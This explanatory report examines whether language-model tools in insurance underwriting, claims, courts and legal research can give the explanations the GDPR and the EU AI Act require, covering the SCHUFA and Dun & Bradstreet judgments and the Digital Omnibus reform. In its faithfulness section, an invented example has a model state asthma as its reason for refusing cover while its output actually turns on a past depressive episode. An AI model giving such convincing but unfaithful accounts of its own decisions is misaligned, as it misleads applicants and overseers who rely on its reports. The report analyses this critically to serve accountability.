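# Explaining automated decisions under the GDPR and the EU AI Act, and whether language-model tools in law and insurance can do it

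## The two laws, the people they protect and the tools in use

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people, or to prepare decisions that a person then approves. Banks and insurers have long done this with scoring formulas. More recently, they and some courts have begun to use language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text. These models can read documents and write answers, recommendations and reasons. Two European Union laws, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 and the AI Act of 2024, give people a right to learn how such a system reached or shaped a decision about them. The GDPR is older than any of these models, and the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before most people had used one. It is therefore not obvious that a tool built on a language model can give the explanations the two laws require.

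For example, a woman applies for life insurance and lets the insurer obtain her medical file, forty pages of hospital letters, test results and her doctor's notes. A language model reads the file together with the insurer's guidelines and recommends refusal, with a paragraph of reasons. An underwriter, the employee who decides whether the company will take on a risk and at what price, approves the recommendation, and the insurer sends her a refusal letter. The applicant now wants to know why she was refused and whether correcting a mistake in the file would help. Before approving the recommendation, the underwriter needed a way to tell how far to rely on it. An authority that inspects the insurer a year later will want to reconstruct what the model received and what it produced.

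### The two laws and the roles they assign

The GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), governs the use of personal data, which Article 4 defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, called the data subject. The organisation that decides why and how to use the data is the controller, and it must give the explanation. Here the controller is the insurer, even if the model runs on another company's servers. The duty to give "meaningful information about the logic involved" applies to automated decisions under Article 22(1), which are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A refusal can fall outside that definition if the underwriter plays a real part in it.

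The AI Act regulates AI systems whether or not they handle personal data, and it covers tools that only assist a human decision. Its strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems, which in law and insurance are those whose intended use is listed in Annex III. Most of those requirements start to apply in December 2027. Article 3 of the Act, as published by the European Commission, distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. If the insurer bought its underwriting tool from a software company, the software company is the provider and the insurer is the deployer. If the insurer built the tool itself using another company's language model, the insurer is both provider and deployer.

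The AI Act leaves the GDPR almost unchanged, as the text of Article 2 in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. A single refusal can therefore give an insurer duties under both laws, as a controller under the GDPR and as a deployer under the AI Act.

### Three audiences

Article 86 is the AI Act's central provision for applicants. In the European Commission's text of July 2026, it lets a person demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from a deployer whose decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right applies if the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. BEUC, a European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, argues in *Consumers right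 to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people who cannot see why an algorithm turned them down for credit or insurance cannot challenge an unfair or mistaken decision.

The underwriter needs an explanation before the letter goes out. Under Article 13 of the AI Act, the provider must make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover matters including the system's accuracy and when it is likely to fail. Those instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". That qualifier matters for language models, whose providers may have little to describe. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to exercise it.

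An authority needs records, and Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically so that their operation is traceable, meaning that someone can later reconstruct what a system received, did and produced in a given case. Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. A competent authority can obtain documentation and logs from the provider under Article 21. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as those that enforce non-discrimination law, can get what they need through the market surveillance authority under the amended Article 77. An inspector can work with technical material that the applicant would not understand, but even a complete log of inputs and outputs does not explain why the system produced a given output from a given input.

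| Audience | GDPR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Affected person | Articles 13–15 (information about automated decisions); Article 22(3) (human intervention, right to contest) | Article 26(11) (notice that a high-risk system is in use); Article 86 (explanation) |
| Professional user | No specific article | Article 13 (interpretable output, instructions); Article 14 (human oversight) |
| Authority | Article 58(1) (power to obtain information) | Article 12 (logs); Article 21 (provider's documents and logs); Article 26(6) and (12) (deployer's logs, cooperation); Article 77 (fundamental-rights bodies) |

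An insurer can tell the applicant only what it knows, and much of what it knows about a tool it has bought comes from the provider's instructions. If the provider cannot explain what drives the tool's output, the insurer cannot explain it in the refusal letter either.

### How a language model turns a file into a recommendation

In outline, the process runs as follows.

1. Software converts the medical file to text and joins it to the insurer's instructions. Often it also adds passages from the underwriting manual that seem relevant. Fetching documents in this way, so that the model's answer can rest on them and cite them, is called retrieval.
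2. The software cuts this text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers.
3. The network passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer it adjusts a token's numbers in the light of the tokens before it, so that "smoking" comes to have different numbers after "stopped" than after "still". Billions of fixed numbers, the model's parameters, determine the adjustments.
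4. From the final numbers the network calculates, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The software picks one, either the likeliest or by a weighted random draw.
5. The software adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation until the recommendation is complete.

In symbols, if x is the whole input and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the answer is

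P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

Under this formula, if the answer opens with "decline", the model generates every later word, including the reasons, given the file and the word "decline". Many current models write out pages of working before they answer, so they generate the recommendation given both the file and the working. In both cases, the stated reasons, meaning the reasons a model writes for its own output, come from the same token-by-token process as the recommendation. They may describe the calculation correctly, but nothing in the five steps guarantees it.

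CEPEJ's *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026), from the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice, describes such tools as predicting words by probability rather than by meaning or truth. This is a fair account of step 4 but a less good one of step 3, where a present-day model may process the content of the file extensively. That processing is hard to explain because it is arithmetic on long lists of numbers, which nobody can simply read.

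In a points-based score, by comparison, the table of points is the whole rule. For example, an insurer might give 40 points for smoking, 20 for treated high blood pressure and 15 for a parent's early heart disease, and refuse anyone with 70 or more (the numbers are invented). An applicant with all three has 75 points and is refused. If she didn't smoke, she would have 35 and get cover. Anyone with the table can work this out for any applicant.

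A language model contains no such table. Training sets its parameters by having the network predict the next token in an enormous body of text, and later by rewarding answers that people or other models rate highly. Nobody writes a rule about smoking, and no single parameter records how much smoking counts. The network is technically a formula, and a company with access to the parameters could print it, but the applicant would not learn from it why she was refused. A scoring formula receives only an entry such as "smoker: yes", whereas the language model receives whatever the doctor wrote, so a change of phrasing can alter the probabilities of its possible outputs. If the software draws tokens at random, the same file can also produce different recommendations on different days.

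### Faithful and merely convincing explanations

Suppose the applicant's file records asthma, with a hospital admission last year, and a depressive episode when she was a student. The model recommends refusal and gives the asthma as its reason. The underwriter finds the admission in the file, finds a guideline on recent admissions, and agrees. Someone then reruns the model on a copy of the file with the asthma removed, and it still recommends refusal. With the asthma restored and the depressive episode removed, it repeatedly recommends acceptance.

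The stated reasons were accurate about the file and consistent with the guidelines, but wrong about what produced the output. A faithful explanation names what produced the output. This one sounded convincing but was not faithful, and the underwriter could not have noticed that by reading it. The second test also yields a counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the person's data would have led to a different result. In this case, the model would have recommended acceptance without the record of depression.

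Given an unfaithful explanation, the applicant may pay for lung tests that could never have changed the result. An authority looking for discrimination against people with a history of mental illness will find asthma recorded as the reason instead. The GDPR calls for faithful explanations of automated decisions, because the Court of Justice of the European Union summarised its Dun & Bradstreet judgment in *Automated credit assessment* (2025) as requiring a description of the procedure and principles "actually applied".

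An explanation can be faithful even if the reason it gives is a bad one. "The model recommended refusal because of a depressive episode twenty years ago" might be a faithful explanation of an indefensible decision. An insurer may be reluctant to send that explanation, but it is the one the applicant can use to contest the decision.

### What insurers, courts and law firms use the tools for

The best European figures on insurance come from EIOPA (2026), the EU's supervisory authority for insurance and occupational pensions. It surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries about generative AI, which includes language models. iason's *Regulatory/Supervisory Pills* (2026) estimates that these insurers write about 80% of the EU's insurance premiums. DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026) reports that 65% already use the technology and another 23% plan to within three years. Most, however,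 are still at the proof-of-concept stage.

The medical-file example is close to what insurers report. In the survey, 64% of uses are internal, and EIOPA's examples include extracting data from medical reports and assisting underwriters. The other 36% are customer-facing. These may lead to services like that of the British insurer Aviva, which in June 2026 began offering initial life-insurance quotes inside ChatGPT, with the application still completed on Aviva's website (Lehtmets, 2026, *The Commission just drew the high-risk AI line for insurers*). Lehtmets also notes that three-quarters of the customer-facing uses in the EU survey had not got past proof of concept. DLA Piper counts only 84 systems that act with some autonomy among the 957 reported uses, but insurers expect more of them in claims, underwriting and fraud detection within three to five years.

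These figures count companies and projects. They don't measure how many applicants a language model has helped to refuse, and a proof of concept may never be used on a real application. According to DLA Piper, insurers tend to buy standard products for general office work but prefer to develop their own applications for core processes, building on other firms' models or open-source ones. So in underwriting, where explanations matter most, an insurer will often be both provider and deployer, while the company that trained the underlying model remains a third party. Some 38% use retrieval, 21% retrain a model on their own data, and 27% do neither.

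Insurers name the difficulty of explaining how a model produced a particular output as one of the main risks, alongside hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models sometimes produce. Mitton and Smith (2026), in *Generative AI EU Market Survey*, report that companies respond by keeping a human in the loop and logging prompts and outputs. They suggest that a firm unable to see inside the model can still compare its inputs with its outputs. This helps with traceability, but whether it explains an output depends on what the firm does with the comparison.

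For courts, CEPEJ keeps a catalogue of digital tools, mostly European, which had 176 entries in June 2026. Of the 51 tools added in 2025, 33 support decisions, a broad category that ranges from summarising texts to calculating scales for sentencing and compensation. A Bulgarian tool drafts judicial acts from case law that judges have selected, and a German project, StruKI, helps to process applications for legal aid. CEPEJ has received no report of a fully automated decision without human supervision. This is consistent with the Council of Europe's guidelines on generative AI in courts, under which people must always have access to a human judge. CEPEJ has also found no evidence so far that AI makes justice fairer or decisions more accurate, and it found no country that has a systematic way of measuring the effects.

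An American survey gives a rough idea of how often judges use AI tools, though American judges work under different rules. LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) reports that 112 of 502 randomly selected federal judges replied in late 2025. Of these, 61.6% used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 5.4% did so daily and 17% weekly, and 38.4% never did. Because only 22% replied, judges with strong views on AI may well be over-represented. The survey itself, *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), found that one judge in four had no official policy on AI in chambers.

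Lawyers use language models mainly for research and drafting, and much of that use is of general-purpose products. CEPEJ added Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot to its catalogue in 2025, partly because legal professionals were increasingly using them. It also warns of "shadow AI", the unauthorised use of public tools inside the judiciary. If a court does not know that a tool is being used, it cannot keep the tool's logs or explain the tool's part in a decision.

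Four invented cases, modelled on these uses, serve as examples from here on:

- A life insurer refuses an application after a language model has read the applicant's medical file and recommended refusal.
- A health insurer uses a language model to compare a patient's claim, with its invoices and medical reports, against the terms of the policy and to recommend payment or rejection.
- A court uses a tool that reads the case file and drafts a judgment, which a judge then edits and signs.
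- A law firm gives its lawyers a research assistant that retrieves legislation and case law and answers their questions with citations.

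## Deciding whether the GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The life insurer can tell the refused applicant that a person made the decision because an underwriter approved it. If the refusal nevertheless meets both conditions in Article 22(1), the insurer needs one of three permitted grounds for it and must give the applicant meaningful information about the logic involved. On two of those grounds, it must also let her contest the refusal before a human. If the underwriter played a real part in the decision, Article 22 does not give her these protections.

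Most disputes are about the word "solely". The other elements of the definition matter too, because they exclude some tools at the outset.

### A decision with serious effects

The GDPR does not define "decision", but the Court of Justice reads the word broadly, to include acts that can affect a person in many ways. A refusal of insurance is plainly a decision in this sense. The law firm's research assistant does not make decisions in ordinary use, since an answer about limitation periods is not a decision about a person. If the firm used the same model to choose which clients to accept, those choices would count as decisions.

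The usual reference for judging a decision's effects is the 2018 guidelines of the Article 29 Working Party, the group of national data protection authorities that preceded the European Data Protection Board. The Board has endorsed them. Their examples of legal effects include cancelling a contract and denying a benefit that the law grants. A decision has a "similarly significant" effect if it seriously affects someone's circumstances or choices, affects them for a long time, or excludes them from something.

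The health insurer's rejection of a claim has a legal effect because it denies the patient a payment she may be entitled to under the policy. Refusing life insurance leaves the applicant without cover and can prevent her from getting a mortgage, so it very probably counts as similarly significant. It is less clear whether a higher premium counts. According to the guidelines, a price can qualify if it is so high that it effectively bars the person from the service. But the threshold is not very high. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the refused contract was for a mobile phone at about ten euros a month, and the Court of Justice still applied the duty to explain.

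### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a German company that sells credit scores to lenders. A score is the probability that a person will repay, calculated from data about that person. After receiving a negative assessment from SCHUFA, a lender refused a loan to someone the Court calls OQ. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

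OQ complained to the data protection authority of Hesse, which took no action, and then sued the authority in the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision. The Court of Justice ruled on 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21) that it can, if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

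The reasoning starts from the broad meaning of "decision", which can include the result of a calculation. Producing the score was profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics, and no human took part in it. The Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score led the bank to refuse a consumer's loan in almost all cases. The score therefore affected the person significantly, even though another company refused the loan.

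The Court also reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation of the logic from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made one. The lender generally could not explain the score either, because it would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. People would therefore lose the protection of Article 22 simply because two companies had divided the work. The Court described Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, which binds companies whether or not the person concerned invokes it.

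### When an insurer nearly always follows a vendor's model

If a software company supplies the underwriting model and the insurer's staff follow 98 of every 100 recommendations to refuse, the recommendation itself is probably the decision under the reasoning in SCHUFA. This applies whether the recommendation is a number or a paragraph of text, because the test in the judgment is how strongly the recipient relies on it.

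The agreement rate is good evidence but not conclusive, because a careful underwriter with an accurate tool would also agree with it most of the time. The overall rate can also mislead because most applications are easy to accept. If the model recommends accepting 900 of 1,000 applicants and refusing 100, staff could reverse half of the refusals and still agree with it in 95% of cases. The insurer should therefore count refusals separately. The finding in SCHUFA likewise concerned what happened after a poor score.

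The controller owes the explanation. SCHUFA was a controller because it collected data and calculated scores for its own business. A software vendor that runs a model on the insurer's files, under the insurer's instructions, is usually a processor, the GDPR's term for an organisation that handles personal data on a controller's behalf. The applicant then exercises their rights against the insurer. The SCHUFA judgment does not move the duty to the vendor, but it makes it harder for the insurer to avoid the duty by arguing that an underwriter signed the decision. Article 28 requires the vendor to help the insurer answer requests from data subjects, so the insurer would benefit from a contract that states what the vendor will disclose about the model.

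If the vendor instead builds its own database of applicants and sells risk assessments to many insurers, its position is close to SCHUFA's, and it would have to explain its assessments itself. The insurer would still be responsible for anything it did automatically with the results.

SCHUFA does not settle whether Article 22 applies when an underwriter carefully considers the whole file but still gives the model's recommendation a great deal of weight. If the underwriter then refuses cover, the refusal "draws strongly" on the recommendation, but it is hard to call it solely automated. The Court was concerned with a gap in protection between two companies and did not have to consider a conscientious reviewer. Until it does, an insurer that relies heavily on a model takes a risk if it assumes that careful review takes its decisions outside Article 22.

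### What makes human involvement real

The Working Party's guidelines warn controllers against fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies the system's output without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. A reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

An underwriter has less authority in practice than in their formal role if they need a manager's written approval to depart from the model, or if their bonus depends on speed. Competence means that the underwriter could have judged the application without the model.

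Unlike a credit-scoring model, a language model often summarises the file as well as recommending a result. If the underwriter reads only the summary, they judge the recommendation on facts the model selected. The summary may omit a specialist's letter that contradicts the diagnosis, for example. To consider all the relevant data, the underwriter must be able to open the original documents, and must do so where the case requires it.

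Actual assessment is the hardest part to prove. If an underwriter approves sixty refusals in a seven-hour day, each based on a forty-page file, they have seven minutes per applicant, or about ten seconds a page, to read the file and reach a decision. Even if it knew nothing about the model, a court could doubt that the underwriter was making the decisions.

Two Amsterdam Court of Appeal rulings of 4 April 2023 show how a court can test such claims. In one, drivers challenged Uber's decisions to deactivate their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said that employees in its risk team had reviewed the cases, and the district court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court found instead that the human review was little more than a symbolic act, and noted that Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge the employees had. In the other ruling, the court treated the fraud probability scores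 and earnings profiles that the ride-hailing company Ola used in allocating rides as part of automated decision-making.

These rulings don't bind courts in other countries, and they came before SCHUFA. Their approach to proof should still apply elsewhere, because Article 5(2) of the GDPR makes every controller responsible for showing that it complies. Uber lost on this point largely because it could not show what its reviewers had done.

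Austria's Supreme Administrative Court ruled similarly two weeks after SCHUFA. The public employment service had developed an algorithm to estimate job seekers' chances of finding work, with its counsellors making the final decision. The court found that this rule was not enough to settle the matter and sent the case back for the lower court to establish how far the estimate would in fact determine the result.

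The timing of the involvement matters too. People who wrote the underwriting guidelines took part in designing the system, but they did not assess this applicant. An employee who looks at the file only after she complains provides a remedy for an automated decision and does not change what it was. The judge who edits and signs a drafted judgment is in a stronger position than most underwriters, with full authority and the whole case file. Article 22 would become relevant if the judge signed drafts without examining the case. (In criminal cases, a separate directive, 2016/680, governs the use of personal data and contains its own rule on automated decisions.)

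### Permitted grounds and the limit on health data

Article 22(2) permits an automated decision if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. For decisions based on contract or consent, Article 22(3) gives the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

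Insurers would naturally rely on the contract exception, but its requirement that the decision be "necessary" is demanding. The Working Party's guidelines treat processing as unnecessary if a less intrusive method would achieve the same goal. A company that receives tens of thousands of applications may be able to show that individual review is impractical, but a life insurer with a few hundred complicated medical files a month would find that harder.

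Even if an automated decision is necessary for a contract, Article 22(4) forbids basing it on special categories of data, including health data, unless the person has explicitly consented to that use or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. Both exceptions also require suitable safeguards. The prohibition covers acceptances as well as refusals, so an insurer whose model automatically accepts healthy applicants and sends only the doubtful ones to an underwriter is still making automated decisions based on health data.

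That leaves most life insurers with explicit consent, which must be freely given. An applicant who can get cover only by agreeing to an automated decision has little freedom to refuse. The insurer has a stronger case if it offers review by an underwriter on the same terms and without a long delay. It also needs a way to proceed when applicants withdraw their consent, which they may do at any time.

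National law can also permit automated decisions. Section 37 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act allows them for claims under an insurance contract if the insurer grants the request, or if it applies binding rules on fees for medical treatment and offers human review when it does not pay in full. These decisions may be based on health data. In Germany, the section could cover part of the health insurer's work, such as checking an invoice against a statutory fee schedule. It does not cover a refusal to insure someone, and a model that judges whether a treatment was medically necessary does more than apply a fee schedule.

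An insurer that makes an automated decision without a valid ground must still explain it, because the duty to explain depends on whether an automated decision exists. The missing ground is a separate breach.

### What the applicant can still learn when Article 22 does not apply

Even if the underwriter really did assess the file, the GDPR still applies to the insurer's use of the applicant's data. Articles 13 and 14 require the insurer to tell her, among other things, the purposes of the processing, its legal basis and who receives the data. Article 15 lets her obtain a copy of her personal data, and Article 5 requires the insurer to process the data fairly and transparently.

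The copy may be more useful than it sounds, because the model's recommendation is a text about her and may itself be her personal data. In *YS and Others* (2014), the Court of Justice held that the legal analysis in an immigration file was not personal data, although the facts about the applicant in it were. In *Nowak* (2017), it held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers are the candidate's personal data. A paragraph on how asthma affects this woman's risk looks more like the examiner's comments. She therefore has a good argument for obtaining the model's stated reasons, subject to the rights of others, including trade secrets, although those reasons may not reflect how the model reached its recommendation.

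Lawyers disagree about whether she can also demand the logic involved. Articles 13, 14 and 15 require a controller to disclose that it makes automated decisions covered by Article 22, and to explain their logic "at least in those cases". On a narrow reading, the duty to explain the logic exists only in those cases. On a wide reading, "at least" sets a minimum, and other kinds of profiling can require an explanation too. Recital 63 of the GDPR, which describes a right to know the logic involved in any automatic processing of personal data, supports the wide reading. A recital guides the interpretation of an EU law but is not itself binding.

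The SCHUFA judgment supports the narrow reading, though only indirectly. The Court was concerned about a gap in protection because OQ could have demanded the logic from SCHUFA only if SCHUFA had taken an automated decision. That gap would not have existed if the duty covered all profiling. The Working Party's guidelines say that giving the information outside Article 22 is good practice, and that controllers must give whatever information is needed to make the processing fair. An applicant can argue that she is owed more, but current case law better supports an insurer that follows the narrow reading. If the tool is high-risk, Article 86 of the AI Act may still entitle her to an explanation.

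### The proposed reform

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The Commission wanted Article 22(1) and (2) to state when automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It also wanted to relax the test of necessity. According to the law firm Philip Lee's summary, a company could use automated decisions to perform a contract "even if a human alternative exists".

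Supporters see this as a clarification. With enough staff, people could make almost any decision about a contract, so a strict reading of "necessary" makes the contract ground almost useless. The digital rights network EDRi objects to the new structure, which its *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) describes as a departure from "a prohibition with limited exceptions". The wording could matter in court because SCHUFA rests partly on the view that Article 22 is a prohibition that protects people even if they never invoke it.

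The Council, which represents the member states, left the Article 22 amendment out of its first compromise text in February 2026. EDRi welcomed the removal in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The second compromise text, in April, restored the amendment in a weaker form. It kept the GDPR's prohibition and three exceptions unchanged, according to the Council of the EU's explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). The point about human alternatives moved to recital 38.

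The Council of the EU's draft of 21 May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), takes the same approach. Recital 38 would allow a company to automate a decision that a human could also make, and would have it choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods. This would give companies an argument about how to interpret "necessary", but a weaker one than the Commission had offered them in the article itself.

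Neither version would help the life insurer much, because the Commission's proposal and the May draft both keep the limit on health data. The insurer would still need explicit consent or a suitable law. The change would matter more for motor or household insurance, where an automated decision often involves no health data.

The May draft leaves the right to an explanation in Article 15 unchanged. It proposes a new exemption from the duty to inform people under Article 13, meant for simple relationships such as that between a craftsman and a client, but it would not cover controllers that take automated decisions. The change to Article 12, on excessive requests, could affect applicants more. People can currently use the right of access to prepare a lawsuit. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a patient who wanted his records for a claim against his dentist did not have to justify his request.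 The Commission proposed letting controllers refuse access requests, or charge for them, if people abused the right for purposes other than protecting their data. An insurer might have used that against an applicant who wanted to contest a refusal of cover.

The Council's May draft would instead require the controller to demonstrate an abusive intention. Recital 35 of the draft gives examples, such as offering to withdraw a request in return for a benefit. It also mentions requests intended to "adversely affect a judicial procedure". Insurers may try to stretch that phrase to cover ordinary litigation. Some governments wanted to let controllers refuse requests they had "reasonable grounds to believe" were excessive. In the Council of the EU's June note, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), the presidency objected that this would impair people's rights and did not match the Court's latest case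 law.

Business groups wanted more from the reform. The Swedish employers' federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Council was backing away from simplification. The presidency answered in the June note that simplification should not rewrite the GDPR's core principles and that the Commission had supplied no impact assessment.

The Council announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against it (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* covers the definition of personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reporting, and mentions no change to automated decisions. An insurer should check Article 22 and recital 38 in the October text (Council document 14756/2026) before assuming that the May wording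 survived.

The European Parliament has not yet adopted a position. Two of its committees have produced a draft report, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU regulations*, and members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to the campaign site behind GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. Rudl expects the Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. The two institutions can negotiate a final text only after that, and until they adopt one, the current Article 22 still applies to insurers' refusals.

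## What an explanation under the GDPR must contain

If the life insurer's refusal is an automated decision, three articles of the GDPR, in almost identical words, require the insurer to inform the applicant about it. Article 13(2)(f) covers data she supplied, such as her answers on the application form. Article 14(2)(g) covers data from other sources, such as her doctor's file. Under both, the insurer must inform her even if she doesn't ask. Under Article 15(1)(h), she can request the information, and the insurer normally has a month to reply. Each article requires the insurer to disclose that it makes automated decisions and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved". The insurer must also describe the significance of the processing and the consequences it envisages for her.

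Neither these articles nor Article 22(3), which lets her contest the decision before a human, contains the word "explanation". It appears in recital 71, which adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". Recitals are not binding, so scholars disagreed for years about whether the GDPR gave anyone a right to an explanation.

### The dispute over a right to an explanation

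In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist...* (2017), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR does not give people a right to an explanation of a particular decision. They distinguished this from an explanation of how a system works in general. A controller usually has to give the information required by Articles 13 and 14 before any decision exists, so that information can only describe the system. Article 15 uses the same words, and they concluded that it requires the same content even if the person asks after the decision. The drafting history also supported them, since the European Parliament had proposed a binding right to an explanation and the final text kept it only in a non-binding recital.

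Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that information is meaningful only if it helps people exercise their rights, such as the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that explaining how a system works can be separated from explaining a particular result, because someone who knows exactly how the system works and what data went into it can work out why it produced that result.

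That is true of a points table but much less so of a language model, because even an engineer who has all the model's parameters and the whole medical file may not know why it recommended refusal.

The Court of Justice settled most of the dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). It held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the decision-making mechanism works and of its result in their case. It took the phrase from the 2024 opinion in the same case by Advocate General Richard de la Tour, an independent adviser whose opinions do not bind the Court. The Court also used recital 71 to interpret the binding article, so the main conclusion of Wachter and her co-authors no longer describes EU law. Their warning that any such right would cover few decisions still applies, because the Court ruled only on automated decisions under Article 22(1).

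### A phone contract for ten euros a month

A mobile phone company in Austria refused to conclude or extend a contract for ten euros a month with a woman the Court calls CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything beyond what it had already told her.

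In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed the GDPR. The agency had given CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally, which did not let her understand how it had reached the score. The ruling became final, but the agency sent her nothing more. CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The City refused, saying the agency had already done enough, and she challenged the refusal in the Vienna Administrative Court.

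That court noticed that the agency's information seemed untrue. The score it had disclosed to CK showed very good credit standing, while the profile behind the refusal showed a customer who could not be relied on to pay ten euros a month. Even a clear account of the disclosed score would therefore not have explained the refusal.

The Vienna court appointed an expert to determine what the agency had to disclose. The expert's minimum list had four items:

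- the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value (for example, an age band)

With these, CK could have recalculated her own score. The expert also wanted the agency to list other scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check that the information was true. According to Richard de la Tour, the list had to cover at least 25 comparable cases, without anonymisation. It would have disclosed other people's personal data, so the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how far CK's right went. The Court answered on 27 February 2025, more than five years after the ruling CK was trying to enforce.

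### What the Court required

The Court began with the words "meaningful" and "logic", which vary between the GDPR's language versions. The Dutch and Portuguese words for "meaningful" are closer to "useful" and the Romanian word to "relevant", meanings the Court treated as complementary. For "logic", the Czech text uses a word for procedure and the Polish text a word for principles. The Court used both in requiring the controller to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to obtain a specific result.

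According to paragraphs 55 and 56, the main purpose of the explanation is to let the person express a point of view on the decision and contest it, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons. Its form follows from this purpose and from Article 12, which requires information to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible.

A complex formula is therefore not enough on its own, and neither is a detailed description of every step (paragraph 59). The Court disagreed with the expert, who thought that CK needed the formula to understand her profile. It also narrowed the request, summarising the Vienna court's question as whether CK could demand an "exhaustive" explanation but omitting that word from its answer. Even so, the person must be able to understand which of her data the system used, and the controller must explain its operations however complex they are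 (paragraph 61).

Under paragraph 62, a national court could find it sufficient, for profiling like Dun & Bradstreet's, to tell the person how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation. The Court refers only to profiling. The life insurer's tool counts as profiling because Article 4(4) defines the term to include automated evaluation of a person's health. The health insurer can rely on paragraph 62 with less confidence, because a tool that only checks a patient's invoice against a list of covered treatments may not evaluate the patient.

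The Court held that CK could use her ordinary right of access to her data to obtain the profile actually used. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain how it had arrived at that profile and why it differed from the score it had shown her (paragraphs 64 and 65).

The Court did not say how CK could check that explanation. Richard de la Tour had wanted the information to be complete enough for her to verify an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the criteria and the result. The Court did not repeat this requirement or endorse the expert's list of comparison cases. An explanation must be true, but the person who receives it may have to ask an authority or a court to check it.

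### Trade secrets

Austrian law had favoured Dun & Bradstreet on secrecy, because paragraph 4(6) of the Data Protection Act generally excluded access to personal data if access would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court ruled that the GDPR does not permit such a general exclusion. The interests must be weighed in each case, and a member state cannot fix the outcome in advance.

Under the judgment, a controller that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the competent authority or court, which then decides whether the person may see all or part of it. Under Recital 63, protecting secrets must not lead the controller to refuse all information.

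EU law defines a trade secret as information that is secret, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. An insurer's underwriting guidelines, the instructions it gives a language model, and the model's parameters could all meet this definition. An inspector would learn very little from the parameters, but the instructions are in ordinary language. If the insurer had instructed the model to treat any psychiatric history as a high risk, an inspector could quickly see that, and the applicant would have a strong interest in knowing it.

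Some of this material may belong to a vendor. An insurer cannot hand over instructions that the vendor never showed it, so before buying the tool, it should secure the right to obtain them and pass them to an authority. Article 58(1)(e) also lets the authority demand information directly from a processor.

### How courts and authorities have applied the judgment

The Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), sent a circular to the trade body for credit agencies twelve days after the judgment. The authority said it would now expect a high standard of explanation, and that a general description of how scoring works would probably not be enough because the explanation had to concern the individual case. It added that it could fine companies that failed to comply.

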